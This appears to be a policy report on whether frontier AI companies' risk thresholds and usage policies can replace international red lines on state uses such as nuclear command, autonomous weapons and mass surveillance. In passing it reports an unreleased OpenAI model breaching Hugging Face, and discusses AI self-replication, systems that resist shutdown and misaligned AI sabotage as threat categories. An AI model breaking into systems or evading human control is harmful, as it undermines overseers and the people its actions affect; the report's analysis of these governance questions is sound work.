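# Company AI risk thresholds and state military and intelligence programs

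## Company risk thresholds, usage policies and red lines for governments

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish rules on how dangerous a model may become before they add safeguards or stop work on it, and separate rules on what customers may do with it. Their customers include armed forces and intelligence agencies, and states also build their own military AI. Campaigners, scientists and many governments want states to agree on outright prohibitions, such as a ban on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Few binding international prohibitions exist, so the companies' existing limits can look like a substitute.

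Whether that trade works depends largely on each rule's addressee, the party whose conduct the rule forbids or requires. A speed limit is addressed to drivers and a crash-test standard to carmakers, so even very good crash tests would not be a reason to repeal the speed limit.

### Three kinds of rule

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a company says it will apply stronger safeguards or halt. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish it from a risk threshold, which sets a limit on the risk itself. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes what the model can do, without estimating that likelihood. OpenAI's capability thresholds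 cover things a system might help someone do or might do on its own, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety.

Companies put these thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Each company writes its framework for itself and can change any part of it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers test whether a model is nearing a threshold. If it is, they tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and strengthen the safeguards on its release. The policies also set conditions for halting development if those measures fall short.

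A company's usage policy says what customers may not do with a model, and the company enforces it by contract and sometimes by monitoring. It applies to a government only while that government is a customer. The model's capability hardly matters, because a customer can break a ban on surveillance with a mediocre model. The company can change its standard terms when it likes, but big customers, including governments, can bargain for different ones. One such negotiation went badly in early 2026. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the main page of a campaign for international prohibitions, Anthropic would not give up two limits, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass domestic surveillance, in its $200 million contract with the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025; "the Pentagon"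 for short).

A red line is a prohibition on an AI behavior or use that holds whatever the expected benefit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines adds that the limit must be international. States would write the rule and it would apply to them first, and each would then pass domestic law to bind the companies on its territory. A state that commits the forbidden act has crossed the red line however careful it was, whereas a company whose model reaches a capability threshold may continue if its safeguards are good enough. Only the states that made the agreement can change it, and they must do so together, although a state can usually withdraw from a treaty.

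### What the Global Call asked for

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Three research and advocacy organizations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), reported that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations had signed. Signatories from AI companies included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

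The signatories asked governments for an international political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. On the Global Call for AI Red Lines page, the organizers list two acceptable outcomes for that date: a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement by willing states that launches negotiations on a treaty. Either would only start the work of writing binding rules, so the deadline is softer than it sounds. The organizers imagine enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and a technical body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

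WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a framework at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, about five weeks before the campaign's deadline. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), published the next day, gives his timetable, which runs well past that deadline.

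The organizers give ten examples of possible red lines, without endorsing any particular one, and sort them into AI uses (what people may do with a system) and AI behaviors (what a system can do). Sorting the same ten by who could break them groups them differently. The last column here is this report's judgment, not the campaign's.

| Example red line | Campaign's category | Who could break it |
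|---|---|---|
| AI given nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions | Use | Only states with nuclear weapons |
| Lethal weapons without meaningful human control | Use | Mainly states; also armed groups |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Mainly states; also companies with enough data |
| AI posing as a human | Use | Anyone who deploys a chatbot |
| Child sexual abuse material, manipulation of minors | Use | Developers, deployers and users |
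| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Developers, political campaigns, states |
| Uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents | Behavior | Developers, including state ones |
| Systems that help build weapons of mass destruction | Behavior | Developers, including state ones |
| Self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorization | Behavior | Developers, including state ones |
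| Systems that humans cannot shut down after losing control | Behavior | Developers, including state ones |

The first row is the cleanest. No company holds launch authority, so no company can delegate it to a machine. A company can at most refuse to supply the machine. The second and third rows are messier. Guyana's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that autonomous weapons are cheap and easy to produce, which puts them within reach of armed groups as well as armies, and a firm with enough cameras and data could run a surveillance program by itself. But the programs that worry people most in both rows belong to governments. Autonomous replication is the reverse case: whoever trains the model is the one who breaks the rule. (A state that trains its own frontier models becomes a developer for this purpose, and no company's framework applies to it.)

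All the red lines that only or mainly states can break fall under "uses". The organizers write that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have begun to put red lines on behaviors into operation, but they make no such claim about nuclear command. They quote OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyberoffensive capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

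The campaign is a little unclear about whom the red lines should bind. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* led its examples with nuclear arsenals and autonomous weapons, which are matters for states. But in the short text that people signed, the purpose of the red lines is to subject all developers of advanced AI to common rules. The organizers later reported that the same six risks kept coming up in their workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. Only one of the three examples that concern states, autonomous weapons, is on that list. Company thresholds can look like a near-substitute for red lines, perhaps partly because the red lines with the widest support are mostly ones that developers can break.

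### The substitution claim at its strongest

The substitution claim is that company-defined thresholds make intergovernmental red lines unnecessary, wholly or in part. There is a good case for it.

A developer sees a model's test results months before diplomats hear of the model, and some of what the developer knows cannot go into a public treaty. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic keeps a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would call for stronger protections, and shares it only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. Treaty drafters would need that list to define "dangerous" for biology, but publishing it might do harm.

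Company commitments on AI safety have had shorter timelines than the talks on autonomous weapons. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for a summit in France early the next year. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that scores of countries ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by agreeing to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Brazil's ambassador, whose country had proposed starting real negotiations, conceded that technology "is moving faster than diplomacy." Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it the 14th year of talking.

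Company commitments can also apply across countries without ratification. The Seoul signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Samsung from South Korea, alongside the large American firms. A company can already check its own model, but a treaty among those countries' governments would need verification that each side trusted. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council in 2025 that the technology for such verification still needed work.

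This argument is fairly persuasive for autonomous replication, since the developer is both the party that could break the rule and the party best placed to notice a breach. The weakness is that the developer also has money at stake. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It recommends that outsiders be able to verify thresholds and that government authorities be able to enforce them, which would give governments a role even in the rules that suit companies best.

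The argument has a different problem when applied to nuclear command. Knowledge and speed help a company restrain itself, but they would help restrain a government only if some further mechanism, such as a contract or control over the running model, made the company's decision affect what the government does. The argument so far includes no such mechanism.

### Who actually makes the claim

None of the Seoul commitments, the American position at the UN or the White House Accord of 2026 defends full substitution, though these are natural places to look for a defence of it. Someone may hold the position elsewhere, but readers of these three have to infer it or piece it together from parts.

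The term "intolerable" comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company makes that judgment itself, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

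That is a strong pledge on paper, and a company could even use it to set a threshold for military use, because the signatories allow thresholds based on "deployment contexts". But they also agreed that their thresholds should align with the international agreements their home governments have joined, which would make little sense if the thresholds were meant to replace such agreements. The UK government announced that 27 nations at the same summit had committed to developing shared risk thresholds of their own. Whatever became of that promise, the governments in Seoul did not think the companies had settled the matter. The Global Call's organizers also see Seoul as a precedent to build on.

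American officials have rejected global AI governance much more bluntly. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He offered instead the freedom of citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the sovereignty of nations, according to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). On national security uses of AI, he appealed to the protections in US law. He praised American companies for making AI reliable and useful but did not mention their risk thresholds. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said get in the way of progress, a view that fits poorly with thresholds that companies wrote with catastrophes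 in mind.

Others drew broader conclusions from the speech. Axios (2025) inferred that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, took Kratsios to be refusing any international oversight of military AI. Both readings are reasonable, and Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). But the substitution claim also holds that company thresholds will take the place of international control, and none of these sources includes that part.

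The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to supplying it. (President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report in the conservative Western Journal, reproduces much of the wording. The accord's premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

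Trump called the Accord "tremendous self-policing" and "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and contrasts self-policing with the sweeping federal legislation that the administration had repeatedly rejected. The Accord therefore most plausibly substitutes for an act of Congress. Newspapers instead set it alongside the campaign for international rules, as in the headline of Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Even as a substitute for domestic legislation, the Accord is tentative, since the signatories allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

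Things have moved quickly since, which is a point in the companies' favor, as few treaties get from signature to hiring auditors in three months. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first board committee review by the same day.

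The controls concern cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems they should not access. The four commitments set no capability level at which a company must stop, and no rule on nuclear command, autonomous weapons or surveillance. A head of government signed the Accord, but all four commitments apply to the companies.

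## What a capability threshold measures and whom it binds

Frontier safety frameworks set capability levels at which a company has to act, which the White House Accord does not. METR counts twelve developers that have published one, including Meta, Microsoft, G42 and the South Korean firm Naver. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here because the Global Call's organizers named them as a start on red lines.

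### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest sequence of steps, and biological weapons are its best-developed example. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with questions about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. Some questions are about how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to find out the most an adversary could get from it. Slower checks can follow, such as laboratory studies or experts trying to draw out harmful help.

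The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which compares them with two levels. A model reaches the High level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering cycle through laboratory equipment without a human. The committee weighs all the available evidence, so test scores alone don't settle the finding.

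OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High capability level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it promises to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company committee makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

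Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same order. DeepMind adds an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that a model does not pass the critical level undetected between rounds of tests. Before DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level, its staff must write a structured argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept that argument. For misuse risks, DeepMind does not require these steps if only Google's own employees use the model.

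Anthropic has moved furthest from this sequence. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after adding the required safeguards and testing the model again. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July as version 3.4. For each of four thresholds, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

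Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must explain in it whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic's firmest promises to delay a model apply only to "highly capable" ones, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

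Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one careful developer stops. The other two companies have made similar allowances. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it judges whether the added risk from its own is acceptable. Anthropic's argument is serious, but a rule that changes with competitors' actions and expected benefits is a poor substitute for a red line.

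The thresholds still influence company decisions. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the finding as one of two reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. The other reason was that another of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

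Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. In 2025 the company had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, so it had left itself little time. By November it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its models now need a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and another before they reach outside customers.

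OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by holding back a product, but it was restraining its own conduct. Whether a threshold can restrain a customer depends on which customers the company was worried about when it wrote the threshold.

### Whose misuse the companies have in mind

Each misuse threshold starts from a threat model, the company's account of who might do harm with the AI model and how. The companies describe these people in some detail.

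| Threshold | Who would gain from the model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | "a well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| OpenAI: High level, biology and chemistry | "novice" actors; the feared result is terrorism "by non-state actors" |
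| OpenAI: Critical level, cybersecurity | "unilateral actors" who might hack military or industrial systems |
| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" |

Most of these people are terrorists, criminals or members of small groups. But "unilateral actors" could include a state that acts alone, and "threat actors", DeepMind's general term for those who misuse its models, could include a hostile foreign state. Neither company explicitly excludes its own government, but a company that sells to the Department of War is unlikely to classify it as a threat actor.

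The companies look at weaker actors because they are trying to measure uplift, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it. A graduate student who wants to culture a pathogen might get a lot of uplift from a good model. A state with its own weapons laboratories would get much less from the same answers, because its scientists already know them. OpenAI includes uplift in its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track by requiring that the harm be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A threshold based on uplift is therefore least sensitive to the actors who could already do the most damage.

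This is truer in some fields than others. A model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws could greatly help a major cyber power, and so could one that speeds up weapons research. In those fields, a company could write a threshold with a strong state in mind, but it would still have to decide what to do when that state is a customer.

Under OpenAI's list of possible safeguards, the company can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them in time, or that it has given access only to people it trusts. The last argument, which OpenAI calls "Trust-based Access", requires that users pose no risk of severe harm "under our threat model". That qualifier makes the test easy for a government to pass, because if the threat model for biology is about terrorists, a defense ministry is almost by definition outside it.

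### Three government uses

Suppose a nuclear-armed state buys a commercial AI model to assess missile warnings and lets it order a launch if commanders do not respond in time. This would break the first red line on the Global Call's list. OpenAI has a nuclear category, but it concerns help with creating or obtaining a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", and a declared nuclear power has no need to hide that it has nuclear weapons. OpenAI is also still studying this category and has set no High or Critical level for it.

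DeepMind's wording comes closer to covering a nuclear launch. Its category for weapons of mass destruction includes the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a nuclear threat, and launching a missile is surely execution. But the critical level within that category applies only to uplift for low to medium resourced actors, which almost certainly excludes a state with missiles, warheads and early-warning satellites.

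The closest clause in the three texts is Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, but adds that it may "come to apply to AI systems deployed within government". An AI in a launch chain seems to be a clear example.

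What follows from that threshold, though, is a duty on the developer to argue that the AI will not commit sabotage. Suppose Anthropic makes the argument and makes it well, so that everyone agrees the model will do exactly what the generals have told it to do. The threshold then gives no reason to keep the model out of the launch chain. The red line would still forbid it, because the prohibition is on a state handing over the decision, even to a machine that follows orders perfectly. (DeepMind has a lower-level threshold for models that might undermine human control, and the same thing would happen there.)

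Suppose an army installs a model in drones that select and attack targets without further human action. None of the three companies has a threshold for conventional weapons. A large enough swarm could kill thousands of people and so meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic names "weapons development" as an example under its threshold for automated research, but that clause covers AI that could do the work of large teams of weapons researchers, so it would not apply to an army that fields a finished drone with a fairly ordinary vision model.

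The third case is an intelligence agency that uses a model to search the phone records, movements and purchases of its country's whole population and pick out people to investigate. This use crosses no threshold in the three frameworks. OpenAI's criteria would make it hard to add one, because the harm must be severe in deaths or dollars and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and a slow loss of privacy and political freedom fits that description badly. DeepMind's exploratory threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior doesn't cover sorting records, though an agency might go on to use a model to influence people. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on how AI affects society.

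Companies could try to revise their current drafts to cover these cases, since the Seoul commitments allow thresholds based on deployment contexts, but they would struggle to find a capability to measure. A simple program that launches nuclear missiles when two sensors agree has almost no capability, yet putting it in charge of the missiles would be terribly dangerous. Making the model better at reading radar might even make the arrangement a little safer. The danger comes from the authority that the state has given the machine, which no test on the model can detect. Surveillance is similar, since even a mediocre model is good enough for it.

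A company could still write a rule against supplying a model for launch decisions at any level of capability. But that rule would be about customers, so it would belong in a usage policy.

### Where states do appear in the frameworks

There are partial exceptions, most of them Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that passed it would have required stronger safeguards than Anthropic then had, and these might well have kept such a program from getting help.

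The word "moderately" excluded the states with the largest programs, perhaps because the model would help them least. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the present threshold for new weapons concerns a well-funded team with good scientists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it has in mind "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". A state program could still resemble such a team. But the weapons must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and the threshold no longer covers nuclear weapons.

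Anthropic's broadest language is in its threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could disrupt the balance of power. Once a model reaches that threshold, its developer should show that the model does not substantially raise the risk of any user causing a catastrophe, even a user who has the support of one of the "top-tier states". Read literally, this would cover American officials using Claude as well as Chinese spies stealing it. This passage comes closer than any other in the three frameworks to restraining a powerful government customer.

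It has two weaknesses. First, the sentence is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone. Second, although the threshold names energy, robotics and weapons development, Anthropic currently tests only for automation of AI research, which it considers the easiest field to assess and the one where AI is probably strongest. These tests could miss a model that transformed weapons design but was mediocre at AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the previous version of the AI research threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence.

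Under its nuclear category, OpenAI says that if a model might help someone build a nuclear weapon, it will tighten its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". This is reasonable because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and OpenAI cannot study nuclear weapons development properly without access to it. But it also makes the company rely on a nuclear-armed state to judge what is dangerous, which may work well against terrorists but does not restrain the state itself.

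States also appear in these policies as potential thieves of model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it however they like, so each company pairs its thresholds with a level of security. Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to a scale from RAND, an American research organization, on which higher levels keep out more capable attackers. For most of its misuse thresholds, DeepMind recommends a level it calls 2+, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It concedes that state actors might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but judges that the harm to innovation from stronger security would probably outweigh the benefit. It recommends level 4 only for models that could fully automate AI research.

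Anthropic has been similarly selective. In May 2025 it decided that its main security standard need not protect against employees whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. It now says that the whole industry would probably need something like level 4 for models that help create new biological weapons or automate research. For its own part, it promises ambitious research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers".

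Better security would keep some states from getting the most capable models, which is arguably good. But a government that buys a model has no need to steal it, and strong security benefits that government by keeping the model from rival states.

### Who keeps access after a model crosses a threshold

A company that finds its model too dangerous for the public can still give it to a few users it trusts, and all three frameworks allow for this. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions" from the classifiers. In its 2024 plans for that system, Anthropic said it would consider a partner's overall trustworthiness and how beneficial the proposed use was.

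Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Its definition of a low-risk release includes small private releases to particular outside organizations, so a pilot project at a defense agency could qualify, though a rollout to a whole army presumably could not.

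OpenAI's Astra shows how a threshold divides users. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get its full capabilities. OpenAI chooses who belongs to that group. The Preparedness Framework does not exclude military or intelligence agencies, and such an agency could make a strong case for inclusion because it defends networks against attack.

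Anthropic had made a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which it gave to selected organizations for defensive security work and kept from the general public. Anthropic's policy did not require this, because none of its four thresholds is about cyberattacks. Going beyond the policy is to the company's credit, but it also means that someone who read only the policy could not have predicted who would get the model.

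A good argument for restricted release is that defenders need time to repair their software before attackers get the same tools, and governments run many of the systems that need repair. But the public then loses access while some governments may keep it, so crossing a threshold can increase a government's advantage over everyone else.

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, is an earlier case of privileged access, although no threshold prompted it. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for scientists there and at two other national laboratories. The planned uses included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI promised to review those uses selectively and to have researchers with security clearances advise on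 safety. It announced no role for the model in launch decisions, and much of the work sounds worthwhile.

OpenAI trains its public models to refuse questions about building nuclear weapons, yet it agreed to help the weapons laboratories with their work on nuclear security. Three months later it published its current Preparedness Framework, under which a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as releasing the weights, may call for a new assessment. If OpenAI installed a new model at a laboratory, it might therefore have to assess the risks again. It could reply that the laboratory's scientists are the sort of people to whom trust-based access applies.

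Some deployments to governments may also be harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every model it has deployed publicly and some that it uses only internally. Claude Gov, the set of Claude versions made for US national security customers, does not fit neatly into either category. Anthropic can include such models voluntarily. It can also redact a report to comply with national security restrictions or its contracts, as long as it discloses that it has done so.

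One provision connects the policy to government sales by requiring Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the policy, to review major contracts for consistency with it. The officer could object to a contract that removed the protections against biological weapons, but would have little basis in the policy's text alone for objecting to a surveillance contract.

### Exemptions in the laws behind the frameworks

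So far, companies have set these rules for themselves. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0. Some laws now require similar documents, and the companies mostly handle those duties separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic deals with California's law in a separate compliance document.

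The companies' texts omit governments, which would matter less if a law could apply thresholds to governments. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, and for countries that regulate to harmonize their rules. But it wants those third parties to govern developers rather than governments. Legislators have mostly chosen to regulate developers too, and they have written exemptions for the state.

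Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor carries out the work. The same paragraph preserves the member states' own powers over national security. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A general-purpose model on public sale also has civilian uses, so its maker keeps its duties under the Act. A system that a contractor builds on that model purely for targeting is exempt, as is a launch system. Surveillance is less clear-cut, because an agency that also uses the system for ordinary policing cannot claim an exclusively national security purpose.

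The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. Unlike the company frameworks, the convention is a treaty that binds the states that join it. But Article 3(4) excludes two of the three test cases, autonomous weapons and nuclear launch, because both are matters of national defense: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

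The treaty's rule on national security is weaker. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. A state could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. If it does not, its other human rights obligations still apply, and these may limit mass surveillance more than any AI law does.

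California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, comes closest to giving company frameworks legal force. Large developers of frontier models must write, publish and follow a framework that addresses catastrophic risk. That includes the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars in damage. The law lists several ways this could happen, and one seems to fit an autonomous weapon: the model acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder if a human did it.

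The legislature then excluded some risks from the definition, including risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore need not treat a lawful American military strike as a catastrophic risk, even if a machine chose the target. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments. It also does not cover unlawful federal activity, so its scope depends on what federal law allows. A Californian regulator would find it awkward to tell the Pentagon that a military operation was illegal.

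New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Neither state's act imposes duties on a government agency merely for using a frontier model.

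## How company rules on military use have changed since 2024

AI companies deal with governments mainly through usage policies rather than thresholds, and they have loosened those policies a great deal since 2024. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI rewrote its rules for every user, Anthropic and Meta made exceptions for selected government customers, and Google withdrew a public promise about what it would build. The dates are weaker evidence than one might expect that defense contracts caused these changes.

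### OpenAI and Anthropic open the door

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version dropped the general ban on military work but kept the ban on weapons, listing their development or use as an example under the rule "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others". OpenAI made the change without announcing it, and the public learned of it two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

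OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the change to The Intercept by saying that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security uses that fit its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that this work had already begun, and that the old ban on "military" uses had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

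The second explanation is probably true but incomplete. A ban on all military use does seem to cover a project to secure open-source software if the Pentagon is involved, but OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive cybersecurity. It removed the whole category instead. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the new policy emphasized legality over safety. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

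Anthropic made a narrower change later in 2024. It kept its general usage policy but wrote exceptions into its contracts with "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons stayed in place. Anthropic said it made the exceptions to adapt its agreements to the "needs, missions, and legal authorities" of governments.

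Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second tier of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model dangerous enough to need the third tier would have come with the ordinary restrictions, even for an intelligence agency. This is an unusual case of a company using its safety framework to limit what a government customer could do.

The limit still appears in Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a public help page dated 16 March 2026. Anthropic says it considers an agency's legal powers, willingness to keep talking to the company, and degree of independent and democratic oversight. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself, contract by contract.

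### Meta and Google follow

On 4 November 2024 Meta opened Llama, its family of open-weight models, to US defense agencies and their contractors. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's involvement.) Llama's acceptable use policy had barred military projects. Meta kept the policy but approved more than a dozen agencies and contractors to use Llama, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024).

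In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons. He argued that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models and that the world would probably settle on one open standard, as it had with Linux. He wanted that standard to be American. His examples of military use ranged from Oracle's work on aircraft maintenance documents to Scale AI's work on planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

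Clegg also wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully, and pointed to principles that the United States and its allies had already endorsed. Meta thus justified relaxing its own rule partly by citing governments' promises, which is nearly the reverse of the substitution claim.

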